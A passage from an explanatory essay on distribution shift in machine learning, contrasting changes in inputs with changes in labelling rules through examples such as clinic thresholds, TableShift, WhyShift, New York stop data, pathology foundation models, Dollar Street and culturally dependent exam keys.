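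Agreement is lowest where culture matters most, though the evidence needs careful reading. In *IndicSafe* (2026), a test in South Asian languages, the kappa between human annotators and a GPT-4o judge was 0.71 for harmful instructions, 0.61 for political manipulation and 0.56 for deliberately ambiguous prompts. Annotators for *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), which covers Southeast Asia, largely agreed on what was "safe" or "harmful" but much less on what was "sensitive". Part of that gap comes from the labelling rule, because the benchmark also used "sensitive" for any text on which no majority formed.

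### Household objects

Object-recognition systems can be less accurate for some societies than for others even when nobody's values affect the labels, as with "toothbrush". *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?* (DeVries et al., 2019) reports tests of six systems on Dollar Street, a collection of photographs of household objects from homes around the world, with each household's income. Accuracy was about 10% lower for homes with incomes below $50 a month than for those above $3,500, and about 15 percentage points higher for photographs from the United States than for those from Somalia or Burkina Faso.

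Systems seem to fail to recognise household objects from some societies mainly because the objects look different and appear in different surroundings. Dish soap varies widely between countries, and a toothbrush may be in a home without a bathroom. A family in Burkina Faso and a family in Ohio could agree on the labels for each other's photographs, perhaps after a brief explanation. A system that fails to recognise the soap has therefore made a mistake by everybody's standard, which is seldom the case when people dispute how to label a joke.

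Even here the categories are partly conventional. *Culture Affordance Atlas* (2025) describes relabelling Dollar Street by what each object is for. One photograph filed under "bed" shows a straw mat. "Bed" is correct if the label means something people sleep on, and "straw mat" is correct if the label gives the object's usual name. A charity counting households without a bed would get a different number depending on which label it used.

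## Does accuracy fall because the inputs change or because the label's meaning changes?

More varied inputs, such as photographs of soap from more countries, can fix covariate shift. Concept shift requires labels from the new setting, or a missing variable that explains why the same input now has a different answer. A developer who misdiagnoses the problem can spend a lot of money on data and still have the same errors.

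### A limit on the error in a new setting

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, worked out how badly a model from one setting can do in another. Let h be a model from some class, such as all rules of the form "flag readings above t". Then

ε_new(h) ≤ ε_old(h) + ½d + λ

- ε_old(h) and ε_new(h) are the model's error rates in the old and new settings.
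- d measures how much the inputs differ. Take two models from the class and compare how often they disagree with each other in each setting. The largest difference that any pair can produce is ½d.
- λ is the smallest combined error of any one model, adding its error in the old setting to its error in the new one.

With finite samples there is one more term, which shrinks as the number of inputs grows.

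To prove the bound, let h* be the model that achieves λ. In the new setting, h's error rate is at most h*'s error rate plus the share of cases where the two models disagree. That share is at most ½d larger than in the old setting, where it is at most the sum of their error rates. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

Suppose the distribution of blood readings is the same at the two clinics from the earlier example, so d = 0. The clinics' rules conflict for the 15% of people with readings between 6.0 and 7.0, and any model must be wrong about each of them in exactly one setting. Its two error rates therefore add up to at least 0.15. A's rule achieves this minimum, with an error of 0 in A and 0.15 in B, so λ = 0.15. The bound on the error of A's rule in B is 0 + 0 + 0.15, which equals its actual error there.

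The bound is often much looser, because a large difference in inputs can be harmless. In a hypothetical setting C, A's rule is correct but 40% of people have readings between 6.0 and 7.0. Then λ = 0 and ½d is at least 0.25, so the bound allows an error of 25% or more, although A's rule makes no mistakes in C.

### Why unlabelled data can't reveal a new rule

You can estimate d without labels by training a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. If it does no better than guessing, d is close to 0. λ, however, depends on the labels in both settings. Ben-David and colleagues expected labelling rules to differ little in practice. One of their examples is adapting a spam filter to a new user, which assumes that people generally agree about what spam is.

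To see why unlabelled data isn't enough, imagine two versions of setting B with the same people and the same readings, but with harm beginning at 7.0 in the first and at 6.0 in the second. A method that uses only the readings must give the same answer for both, even though the error of A's rule is 0 in the first and 15% in the second. A million more readings wouldn't change this. But if a doctor labelled just 20 random patients by B's standard in the second version, there would be about a 96% chance (1 − 0.85²⁰) that at least one label contradicted the model.

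Training methods that make old and new inputs look alike have the same limitation. They also often align backgrounds or colours instead of the features that determine the label, as *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) explains. On that paper's three tests, most existing methods did poorly in the new setting, and some did worse than ordinary training.

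A developer with a few labels from the new setting can combine them with the old ones by minimising

α × ε_new(h) + (1 − α) × ε_old(h)

Ben-David and colleagues proved that this blend differs from the error in the new setting by at most (1 − α)(½d + λ). In the clinic example, this bound is 7.5 percentage points when α = 0.5 and 1.5 points when α = 0.9. But a high α makes the model depend on a small sample, so the best α varies with the number of new labels.

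### TableShift and changes in base rates

In 2023, two groups studied which kind of shift lowers accuracy more in real tabular data, such as survey answers and hospital records.

*Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2023) assembles 15 yes/no prediction tasks and tries 19 training methods. For each task, it holds out a group, such as pupils at ten schools, and trains on the rest. The table below shows a well-tuned standard model's results on six of the tasks. The last column is the difference in how common a "yes" is between the held-out group and the rest, calculated from the published squared differences.

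| Prediction | Groups differ by | Drop in accuracy (points) | Difference in base rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pupil's next answer is correct | school | 34.5 | 26 |
| Borrower repays home-equity loan | estimated credit risk | 22.6 | 31 |
| Person has public health insurance | disability | 14.5 | 41 |
| College has a low completion rate | type of college | 11.2 | 18 |
| Child has high blood lead | poverty | 5.1 | 5 |
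| Worker earns at least $56,000 | region | 1.3 | 8 |

These drops aren't typical, because Gardner and colleagues accepted only tasks with a significant drop. Where there was no obvious group to hold out, they tried each candidate group and kept the one that gave the largest drop.

Across tasks and models, accuracy fell more when base rates differed more (a correlation of about 0.7). In the lead task, for example, all twelve methods scored 97.1% on the familiar group and 92.0% on the other, presumably because they predicted "not high" for nearly every child. Accuracy fell by about five points because high lead was about five points more common in the second group, not because anything useful the methods had learned about lead failed to transfer.

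But a change in base rate can have either cause. In the clinic example, 10% of people are high-risk by A's rule and 25% by B's, though the inputs are the same. The share could also rise from 10% to 25% under the same rule if the new clinic had more people with high readings.

Gardner and colleagues tried to measure concept shift directly. They ran inputs from both groups through a neural network trained on the first group and compared its internal activations. The calculation used no labels from the second group, so the result for the two clinics would be 0. Unsurprisingly, this measure correlated at 0.99 with their measure of covariate shift. That correlation seems to depend mostly on two intensive-care tasks, where both measures are in the tens of billions, while no other task exceeds 14 million on either.

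They suggest, as an exploratory finding, that changes in the inputs may account for most of the fall in accuracy that base rates don't explain. I don't think their measure can support this, because it would give the same result if the labelling rule had changed. Their finding about training methods is firmer. Methods designed for robustness narrowed the accuracy gap between the familiar group and the new one mainly by doing worse on the familiar group, and no method consistently beat standard ones.

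### WhyShift and the two parts of a drop

The other group did use labels from both settings. Liu, Wang and colleagues, in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, built a benchmark called WhyShift from five data sets on American census answers, traffic accidents and taxi rides. They tested 22 methods in more than 86,000 configurations. To split a drop in accuracy into two parts, they used a method called DISDE, which works roughly like this:

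1. Let p(x) and q(x) be how common an input is in the old and new settings. Give each input a weight proportional to p(x)q(x) / (p(x) + q(x)), which is high only if the input is common in both. This defines a shared population.
2. Estimate the model's error on the shared population with the old setting's labels, and again with the new setting's labels. The inputs are the same both times, so the difference is due to a change in P(y|x).
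3. Attribute the rest of the drop to inputs that are more common in one setting than in the other.

In the two-clinic example, the shared population is the same as each clinic's own. The error there is 0% with A's labels and 15% with B's, so the method correctly attributes the whole drop to P(y|x).

The table gives the results for seven pairs of settings. The last column, R², measures how well a straight line predicts a model's accuracy in the new setting from its accuracy in the old one. An R² of 1 means a perfect fit.

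| Prediction | From → to | Drop (points) | Share due to P(y\|x) | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income of at least $50,000 | California → Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
| Moved house in the past year | Mississippi → Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
| Taxi ride of at least 30 minutes | New York → Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
| Public health insurance | Nebraska → Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
| Severe traffic accident | California → Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
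| Public health insurance | 2010 → 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
| Income of at least $50,000 | mostly young → mostly older Californians | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |

Liu and colleagues chose these pairs to cover a range of shifts, and they created the last one by changing the mix of ages. Their broader result, from 169 pairs where accuracy fell by more than 8 points, is more informative. In 87.2% of those pairs, a change in P(y|x) accounted for over half of the drop.

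*Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023), an expanded version of the paper last revised in August 2025, covers eight data sets, 172 pairs and 45 methods. Changes in P(y|x) were again the most common. Robust training did no better than ordinary training. The type of model a method used and how the researchers tuned it mattered more than how the method defined the shifts it should withstand.

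On the best available evidence from tabular data, accuracy usually falls because the relation between input and label changes. TableShift doesn't really contradict this, since its measure couldn't detect such a change.

### A missing variable or a different meaning?

P(y|x) can change without the label's meaning changing. "At least $50,000" means the same thing in California and Puerto Rico, but a person's age, job and education predict it better in one place than in the other.

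To identify the people most affected, Liu and colleagues trained one model on each place's labels over the shared population, then fitted a small decision tree to find where the two models disagreed most. The tree picked out college graduates in business and education. These jobs depend on communication, and people in Puerto Rico mostly speak Spanish, so the researchers added each person's English proficiency from the census to the inputs. This substantially reduced the part of the drop due to the change in P(y|x), and accuracy in Puerto Rico improved for all 22 methods.

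P(y|x) differed between the two places, but P(y|x, c) was similar once c, English proficiency, was included in the inputs. Adding this column turned much of the concept shift into a covariate shift. The same column didn't help when a Californian model was applied to South Dakota, though, and the paper presents the case as an illustration rather than a rigorous analysis.

Adding 250 labelled examples from the affected group improved accuracy in Puerto Rico more than adding 250 randomly chosen ones did.

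Whether a missing variable exists depends on why the clinics differ. If patients at B come to harm at lower readings because of some inherited condition, a test for that condition might allow one model to serve both clinics. But if B's doctors just prefer to treat earlier, no fact about the patient would help, and the only useful extra input would be the name of the clinic.

DISDE would give the same result in both cases. Most of WhyShift's labels have fixed definitions, such as a ride of 30 minutes, so its large shares probably reflect missing variables more than different labelling conventions. Public health insurance may be partly an exception if states have different rules on who qualifies. Groh argues that the standard categories of shift describe symptoms, and that the cause lies in how people create, collect and curate the data. The Puerto Rican case fits this argument. The researchers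 learned from the 89% share due to P(y|x) that more Californian data wouldn't be enough, but they had to think about language and jobs to find a remedy.

Liu and colleagues expect changes in P(y|x) to be rarer for images and text, because a picture usually contains most of what you need to label it. That seems right if the same people label everything, but it's less clear when the annotators change. Annotators in Singapore and South Africa, for example, often labelled the same post differently. A data set labelled by one group of annotators can't contain this kind of shift, so the lack of it in most image and text benchmarks isn't evidence that it's rare once models are in use.

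### Police stops in New York

Sometimes a model does worse on one group mainly for reasons other than either kind of shift. The clearest example comes from an analysis that Koh and colleagues ran while choosing data sets for WILDS.

New York's "stop-and-frisk" policy let police stop, question and possibly search people on reasonable suspicion, which requires less evidence than an arrest. Officers had to file a form after each stop, and the recorded reasons included "furtive movement", according to *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data* (2018). *Sequential Sensitivity Analysis for Multiple Assumptions* (2026) reports that stops fell from more than 500,000 in 2012 to about 45,000 in 2014, after a federal court case and a change of mayor.

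Koh and colleagues used the records as a realistic example of data shaped by biased policing. They oppose the policy, which they describe as racially discriminatory, and didn't want to improve it. The task was to predict whether a person stopped on suspicion of carrying a weapon had one. The inputs were 29 details that an officer could observe before the stop. Officers found a weapon in only 3.5% of stops.

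A logistic regression was trained on stops from 2009 and 2010 and tested on stops from 2011 and 2012. The threshold was set so that the model flagged 60% of all the people in the test data who had a weapon. Its precision, the share of flagged people who had a weapon, was lowest for Black people and in the Bronx.

If distribution shift caused the lower accuracy, a model trained only on the affected group should do better on that group. To test this, one model was trained on 155,929 stops of Black people and another on the same number of stops of people of all races. The same comparison was made for the Bronx, with 69,129 stops per model. Because the two training sets in each comparison were the same size, the amount of data couldn't explain a difference in accuracy.

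| People stopped | Precision, trained on everyone | Precision, trained only on the affected group |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 13.5% | 13.1% |
| Hispanic | 18.3% | 17.4% |
| White | 36.2% | 36.0% |
| In the Bronx | 7.5% | 7.4% |
| In Manhattan | 22.4% | 20.7% |

Training on the affected group didn't help, and data wasn't scarce, since Black and Hispanic people made up more than 90% of the stops. Koh and colleagues conclude that the records are noisier for some groups, perhaps because of biased policing, and that better predictions might need information that isn't on the form. They didn't try group DRO, which minimises error in the worst-performing group, because they thought it was unlikely to help.

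The conclusion that shift isn't to blame seems sound, at least for a simple model like this one. "Noisier" needs some care, though, because precision also depends on what share of the people stopped have weapons. Among people stopped on suspicion of having a weapon, Black people were a fifth as likely as White people to have one. Suppose a model flags 60% of people with weapons and 10% of people without, whatever their race. If 15% of the people stopped have a weapon, its precision is 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.085), or 51%. If 3% do, it is 0.018 / (0.018 + 0.097), or 16%. So the gap would exist even if the forms were equally informative for everyone. Both problems probably arose because officers stopped Black people on weaker grounds.

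The labels may be wrong too. According to *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2019), police made over 4 million stops between 2008 and 2013 but only about 350,000 searches, and the records show whether there was contraband only if an officer searched for it. Someone who carried a weapon but wasn't searched would be labeled as not having one. If officers searched some groups more thoroughly than others, the size of this error would differ by group, and retraining on the same labels wouldn't reveal it.

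### Accuracy on the line

If you plot many models' accuracy on new data against their accuracy on familiar data, the points often fall close to a straight line. Most models lose accuracy on the new data, but the ones that did best before still do best. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) reports this pattern for variants of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and for the satellite and wildlife images in WILDS. It held across model types, amounts of training data and training times. The pattern was weaker on some other data, including the tissue images in Camelyon17 and some artificial distortions of CIFAR-10.

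Where the pattern holds, a hospital could choose a model by its published score, even if it couldn't expect the same score on its own patients, and researchers could improve performance on shifted data by improving it on the original data. The pattern is also why Koh and colleagues ask people who submit a new method to WILDS to report performance on both kinds of data, since a method that raises both scores may simply produce a better model that is no less affected by the shift.

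TableShift's 19 methods also show a correlation of 0.81 between accuracy in the two settings, but that figure pools all 15 tasks. Some tasks are easier than others in both settings, which produces a correlation even if the ranking of methods within each task is random. On the school task, for example, CatBoost scored 94.3% on familiar schools and 58.4% on new ones, while XGBoost scored 93.0% and 59.1%. The difference at the new schools is within the margin of error, so the pooled correlation wouldn't help a new school choose between them.

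WhyShift is more useful here because it fits a separate line for each pair of settings. The lines fit well when the inputs changed (R² of 0.75 and 0.84) and poorly when P(y|x) changed (0.04 to 0.51).

### When the line breaks

The clinic example shows why a change of rule can do this. Suppose a model flags readings above t, where t is between 6.0 and 7.0, and m is the share of people with readings between t and 7.0. The model's accuracy is 1 − m by A's rule and 0.85 + m by B's. These always add up to 1.85, so among these models, the one that scores best in A scores worst in B.

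Models with thresholds above 7.0 miss people whom both clinics call high-risk, so raising the threshold lowers both scores. If these weak models were plotted with one score against the other, the line would rise. It turns downwards among the best models, but someone who saw only the weak ones might reasonably expect it to keep rising.

Accuracy can also fall when a model relies on a shortcut, a feature that is correlated with the label but doesn't determine it. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) demonstrates this with objects whose shape determines their label and whose colour is only correlated with it. The colour matches the label 98% of the time in training but only 2% of the time in the test. Ordinary training produced a model with close to 99% accuracy on the training data and about 14% on the test, while a model that used only shape scored about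 85% on both. The first model's accuracy fell because the relation between colour and label changed, even though the label's meaning stayed the same.

Wrong labels can have a similar effect. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can be enough to make the correlation negative. A plausible explanation is that a model can fit mislabelled examples only by using details unrelated to the right answer. Relying on those details may do little harm on familiar data but a lot on data where they vary differently. If so, correcting training labels could help more in a new setting than scores on the old test set suggest.

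### Do benchmarks test the wrong kind of shift?

These exceptions raise a doubt about benchmarks where accuracy on the line holds. If the best model on familiar data is also the best on new data, any shortcuts it uses can't have lowered its accuracy much on the new data. A high score on such a benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a model avoids shortcuts.

*Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* (2022) reports results on coloured MNIST digits, where colour goes with the label in two domains and against it in a third. Ordinary methods do well on the first two and badly on the third. Adding another domain where colour goes with the label left the worst accuracy far below the median, while adding one with the reverse pattern left it much closer. A held-out domain exposes a shortcut only if the shortcut stops working there, and holding out a new hospital or country doesn't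 guarantee that.

Liu and colleagues similarly criticize existing shift benchmarks for concentrating on changes in the inputs. Using popular data sets such as Adult and COMPAS, they trained a model on the largest demographic group and tested it on the smallest. Its error on the smallest group was only slightly higher than that of the best model for that group, so the relation between input and label was mostly the same in both groups. A method that looks robust on such data hasn't been tested on a change in that relation.

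One reply is that a benchmark should resemble the changes people meet in practice. A colour that reverses its meaning is an extreme case, and a hospital that wants to know how a model will do at another hospital may learn more from Camelyon17 than from coloured digits. This is a fair defence if the other hospital uses different dyes, but not if it uses different diagnostic rules, and nobody can tell from the old data whether it does.

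A small labelled sample from the new setting helps even without retraining. In the Puerto Rican case, Liu and colleagues compared ways of choosing among models trained on Californian data. Three rules based on Californian results led to similar accuracy in Puerto Rico, but choosing by accuracy on Puerto Rican labels did substantially better.

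## Do larger models and more varied training data close the gap?

Most of the training methods that Koh and colleagues tried on WILDS failed to reduce the drops in performance. A simpler remedy is to build a larger model and train it on more varied data. A model trained on tissue images from hundreds of hospitals should have less trouble with a new dye, and training on photos of kitchens in sixty countries should help a model recognise more kinds of soap.

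In Ben-David and colleagues' bound, d measures the difference between old and new inputs, and λ measures the conflict between the two settings' labels. More varied training data should shrink d but may leave λ unchanged. Such data is therefore most likely to close the gap where λ is close to zero, as it is for tumours in lymph nodes.

### Tumours at unseen hospitals

Old methods still do badly on Camelyon17, the WILDS set of lymph-node images from five hospitals. *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) reports a new run of the standard WILDS network, trained from scratch on images from three of the hospitals. Its accuracy was 96.6% on new images from those three hospitals, but 78.7% and 67.3% on images from the other two.

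Foundation models do much better. These are large models that learn from broad collections of data, usually without task labels, and that other people then adapt to particular jobs. Koyun (2026), in *PRISM*, tested eight of them on the same five hospitals:

1. Take 20,000 small images from each hospital, half of them showing tumour, and run them through the foundation model, which turns each image into a list of numbers. The model itself doesn't change.
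2. Train a very simple classifier on the numbers and labels from one hospital.
3. Test it at each of the other four. With five hospitals, this makes 20 pairs.

The average AUC at the new hospitals ranged from 0.885 for CLIP, a general model trained on web pictures and captions, to 0.996 for Virchow2, a model trained on tissue slides. These results can't be compared directly with the 67.3% because AUC isn't accuracy and Koyun didn't use the official WILDS split. Still, an AUC of 0.996 with labels from one hospital leaves little room for improvement.

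Memorised test images probably don't explain this. *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models* (Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens, 2026) reports that Camelyon appears in the disclosed training data of only one of 20 such models, though some developers disclose only part of their data.

Adjusting the colours of the images can also close most of the gap. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (2026) describes a small network whose AUC was 0.998 at its training hospitals and 0.754 at a new one. Converting every image to a common set of dye colours raised the AUC at the new hospital to 0.984, and simply standardising each image's colour channels instead raised it to 0.987. On this task, then, large models help mostly by handling colour differences that people can also remove directly.

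### Animals, land use and wealth

Progress on other WILDS tasks has been slower. The 2026 figures below come from *Proposal2Adapter* (2026), and the original figures come from Koh and colleagues' ordinary training.

| Task | Measure | Original | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FMoW | accuracy in the worst region | 32.3% | 46.5% |
| PovertyMap | lower of the urban and rural correlations | 0.45 | 0.58 |
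| iWildCam | F1 score at new cameras, averaged over species | 31.0 | 35.2 |

The first two results are for a method that adjusts the model to each new place using a few images from that place. The third is for a version of CLIP with ordinary fine-tuning, which is further training on the task's own labels. CLIP dates from 2021, so these aren't the best scores anyone could get today. The PovertyMap comparison is also rough because the result comes from a single split of the data.

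On FMoW, accuracy in the worst region is still more than 12 percentage points below the overall accuracy of 59.0%. A rival method was more accurate in the worst region but less accurate overall.

Broad training helps with the wildlife photographs. *Who Needs Labels?* (2026) reports that a model trained from scratch on iWildCam reached an F1 score of 29% on images from familiar cameras and only about 10% on images from new ones. It classified 93% of its training images correctly, so undertraining doesn't explain the low scores. But broad training isn't enough by itself. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) shows that CLIP does poorly on both iWildCam and FMoW without fine-tuning, so someone still has to supply labels for the task.

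### Which hospital did the slide come from?

Pathology models transfer well between the Camelyon hospitals, but their features still encode which hospital a slide came from. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) found that the features of ten models predicted the hospital more accurately than the type of cancer. *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology* (Kömen, de Jong and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to 20 models and 34 medical centres. According to BIFOLD, the Berlin institute where several of the researchers work, the models' features predicted the hospital with 88–98% accuracy.

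This happens because training without labels rewards a model for capturing whatever recurs in the images, and a laboratory uses the same dye and scanner for every slide.

The signature is harmful when the hospital correlates with the label. Suppose a training set has 1,000 images from a cancer centre, 900 of them with tumour, and 1,000 from a general hospital, 100 of them with tumour. A classifier that uses only the hospital's dye gets 90% right but misses every tumour at the general hospital. Kömen and colleagues found a real case in which a classifier confidently called a clearly malignant image normal because it came from a hospital that the classifier associated with healthy tissue.

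In Koyun's test, the dye couldn't help the classifiers predict the label, because each was trained on one hospital at a time, with equal numbers of tumour and normal images. The high scores are therefore good evidence that the models can recognise tumours under a new dye, but weak evidence about how a classifier trained on an unbalanced mixture of hospitals would perform.

Grisi and colleagues measured how much each model's features depend on the hospital. For each image, let s be its average distance to the five nearest images of the same tissue class from other hospitals, and o its average distance to the five nearest images of the other class from its own hospital. The margin is

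(o − s) / (o + s)

If it is positive, the tissue influences the model more than the hospital does. If it is negative, the model treats a tumour from one hospital as more similar to healthy tissue from the same hospital than to a tumour from elsewhere.

The median margin on Camelyon was positive for 13 of the 20 models. Even for Virchow2, which had one of the two highest medians, 12.9% of images had a margin of zero or less, compared with 99.3% for Hibou-L, the worst model. When Grisi and colleagues trained classifiers on data where hospital and tumour were increasingly correlated, models with higher medians lost less accuracy. The rank correlation was 0.88 at the training hospitals and 0.64 at new ones, so the margin predicts accuracy loss, but less well at new hospitals, where prediction matters most.

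Scale seems to reduce the signature on average. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) cites a correlation of 0.69 between the amount of training data and robustness across Kömen and colleagues' 20 models. But DINOv2-B, a control trained on everyday photographs, had a higher median margin than 11 of the 20 pathology models. It was also worse than all of them at recognising tumours, so low sensitivity to the hospital does not by itself make a model useful.

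Training aimed at the problem has done more than size alone. In *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026) further trained ten models to ignore differences in dyes and scanners. They scored the models with Kömen and colleagues' robustness index, which counts the same two kinds of neighbour and runs from 0 (hospital dominates) to 1 (tissue dominates). The average score rose from 0.72 to 0.87. On Camelyon, whose hospitals contributed no data to the extra training, Phikon-v2 rose from 0.02 to 0.70, but its predecessor, Phikon, rose only from 0.01 to 0.24. Filiot and colleagues work for Waiv, a company that develops such models, so an outside replication would be useful.

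### Photographs from many countries

ImageNet is the usual measure of progress in recognizing everyday objects. Richards, Kirichenko and colleagues (2023), in *Does Progress On Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Real-World Generalization?*, checked whether 98 models that differed in ImageNet accuracy differed as much on other tests, including Dollar Street, the collection of household photographs from rich and poor homes.

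| Test | Gain for each point gained on ImageNet | Total gain, weakest to best (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Dollar Street | 0.53 | 18.9 |
| Rebuilt ImageNet test set | 1.18 | 37.7 |
| ObjectNet (objects in odd positions) | 1.46 | 51.8 |
| Sketches | 1.37 | 63.0 |
| Artistic renditions | 1.50 | 73.4 |

By these figures, models have improved much faster at recognising drawings of objects than at recognising objects in homes in other countries.

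The gap between Europe and Africa on Dollar Street also grew, because accuracy rose almost twice as fast for European homes. Richards and colleagues write that the gap more than tripled between the weakest models and the best. This comparison is a bit misleading, because a model that recognises very little anywhere can't have a large gap. ResNets, a family of older but competent models, had an average gap of 14.5 points, compared with 17.0 for the best CLIP model. On GeoDE, a similar collection from six regions, accuracy rose much more evenly across regions.

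Neither larger models nor more training data narrowed the gap. What did help was retraining only the last layer of one model, the part that turns its features into labels, on Dollar Street's own photographs:

| | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Regional gap before | Regional gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dollar Street | 23.5% | 76.8% | 17.1 | 5.5 |
| GeoDE | 65.4% | 77.0% | 4.9 | 1.6 |

The features stayed the same, so the model already had most of the information needed to recognise these objects but had not connected it with Dollar Street's labels. Part of the improvement probably came from learning the data set's labelling conventions, meaning which categories it uses and how it applies them. That can't be the whole explanation, because the model also improved on GeoDE without training on it.

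Newer measurements show some improvement, but the gap remains. *DINOv3* (2025) reports that Meta's model of that name did 23% worse on the lowest-income homes than on the highest-income ones. The relative difference between Europe and Africa was a little over 14%, down from more than 17% for the previous version. *STAMP* (2026), a study of how to predict which models will cope with new data, reports that better models were more accurate on homes at every income level, with larger gains on richer homes.

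### How a benchmark can select the worse model

A developer can't try every design in every country, so she compares designs on a benchmark and keeps the one that scores highest. If the benchmark's images come mostly from a few rich countries, she may keep a design that does worse elsewhere.

Pouget, Beyer and colleagues (2024) studied one such decision in *No Filter*. Developers of models like CLIP usually discard web pictures whose captions aren't in English. Pouget and colleagues trained some models only on English picture-caption pairs and others on pictures from the whole web, with the captions machine-translated into English. Both kinds processed 10 billion examples during training, and each figure is an average over three models.

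| Test | English only | Worldwide, translated | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 70.4% | 68.2% | −2.1 |
| COCO, find the caption for a picture | 59.3% | 54.0% | −5.3 |
| COCO, find the picture for a caption | 42.9% | 37.8% | −5.1 |
| Dollar Street | 48.5% | 50.0% | +1.4 |
| GeoDE | 91.8% | 92.8% | +1.0 |
| MaRVL | 68.3% | 70.0% | +1.7 |
| Landmarks around the world | 43.8% | 49.5% | +5.6 |

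All seven differences are statistically significant. A developer who looked only at ImageNet and COCO, a popular set of captioned photographs, would choose the English-only model, which is worse on all four other tests. When that model misidentified a landmark, it typically named a similar one in the West. For example, it labeled the Milad Tower in Tehran as the CN Tower in Toronto.

Native speakers of Indonesian, Mandarin, Swahili, Tamil and Turkish chose the concepts and pictures in MaRVL. The worldwide data helped with Indonesian, Turkish and Mandarin but made little difference for Tamil and Swahili.

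The gains on household objects were small, but they were larger for poor homes. On Dollar Street, the English-only model correctly identified the object in 29.9% of pictures from the poorest homes and 62.4% from the richest. Training on worldwide data narrowed this gap from 32.5 percentage points to 27.4, which is still very large.

These results qualify the accuracy-on-the-line pattern. Among Richards and colleagues' models, a higher ImageNet score nearly always went with a higher Dollar Street score. But when Pouget and colleagues kept the model and the amount of training the same and changed only where the pictures came from, the two scores moved in opposite directions. ImageNet may therefore be a reasonable guide to which model is stronger overall, but a bad way to decide which training data to keep.

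The conflict can be avoided. Pouget and colleagues found that models trained first on worldwide data and then briefly on English pairs matched or beat English-only models on the Western tests, and still did better on the others. Meta reports that *Meta CLIP 2*, trained on worldwide data from the start, beat its English-only counterpart by 0.8% on ImageNet.

### A hundred billion pictures

Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, tested variety on a much larger scale. They trained models on 1, 10 or 100 billion different pairs of pictures and text. Every model saw 100 billion examples in total, so those with smaller collections saw the same pairs many times. The results for their largest model were:

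| | 1 billion pairs | 10 billion | 100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, error | 29.6% | 25.6% | 24.9% |
| Dollar Street, name the object, error | 50.0% | 48.6% | 47.4% |
| Dollar Street, guess the location, error | 64.6% | 59.1% | 53.7% |
| Dollar Street, gap between income groups (points) | 32.2 | 33.0 | 32.1 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that more varied training data helps with cultural diversity and reduces disparities in performance. The benefit for cultural diversity is mainly in guessing the location. On naming objects, a hundredfold increase in variety reduced the error by only 2.6 points. The claim about disparities doesn't hold in general for the income gap, which narrowed from 32.5 points to 29.0 for their smallest model but didn't narrow for the two larger ones.

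They also found that common quality filters, which use a model to remove pictures that don't seem to match their text, improved performance on Western benchmarks but harmed it on the culturally diverse ones. The model can mistake pictures of unfamiliar things for poor matches and remove them.

Researchers who study pictures from many countries consider it a strength if a model can tell where a picture comes from, whereas those who study pathology consider it a weakness if a model can tell which hospital made a slide. Both can be right, because an image's origin is useful if the correct answer depends on it but a dangerous shortcut if it merely happened to go with the answer in the training data.

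### Exam keys and translated questions

Developers of language models often test them on exam questions, so the labels are the answers in the exam's key. To test the models in other languages, developers can translate the questions, but they usually keep the same key. Suppose an American exam asks at what age people may buy alcohol, and the key says 21. A German reading the translation would reasonably answer 16 or 18, depending on the drink, and would be marked wrong.

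A larger model might score higher on such a question by detecting that it comes from an American exam, but a German user who asked the same question would then get a worse answer.

Singh, Romanou and colleagues (2024), in *Global MMLU*, deal with cultural and linguistic biases of this kind in multilingual versions of MMLU, a widely used set of exam questions on many subjects. One way to find out how much they matter is to separate the questions that depend on a particular culture from those that don't, and to score each part. In this invented example, 200 of 1,000 questions concern American law, customs or history, and the last column replaces them with 200 questions written in the country where people will use the model:

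| | 800 general questions | 200 American questions | Total | Total with 200 local questions instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | 640 right | 180 right | 82.0% | 76.0% (120 local right) |
| Model Q | 656 right | 150 right | 80.6% | 80.6% (150 local right) |

P scores highest on the original exam only because of the American questions. Translating all 1,000 questions perfectly wouldn't change that, because the problem is the questions' content.

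Another reason medicine needs local tests is that the same question can have different answers in different settings. An exam in setting A might describe a patient with a blood reading of 6.5 and give "low-risk" as the answer. To use that exam in setting B, doctors would have to change the answer key as well as translate the questions. A model could get full marks on a translation that kept A's key and still give B's patients the wrong advice.

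### When a model marks the answers

Multiple-choice questions can be scored with an answer key, but for longer answers, developers often use another language model to grade whether each one is right, safe or helpful. These grades serve as the labels, and the score is the share of answers that pass.

Suppose two models answer 100 medical questions, and A's and B's conventions disagree on 15 of them. The first model always follows A's convention, the second always follows B's, and neither makes other mistakes. A grader that has learned A's convention gives the first model 100 and the second 85, while a doctor in B would reverse those scores. Asking more questions of the same kind makes the wrong ranking more certain, as it did with annotators who had all learned the 7.0 rule.

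Giving the grader a reference answer written in B should mostly solve this, because the grader then only has to judge whether two answers match. That isn't always easy. PHYBench's automatic grader rejected an equivalent formula, though better software could fix that.

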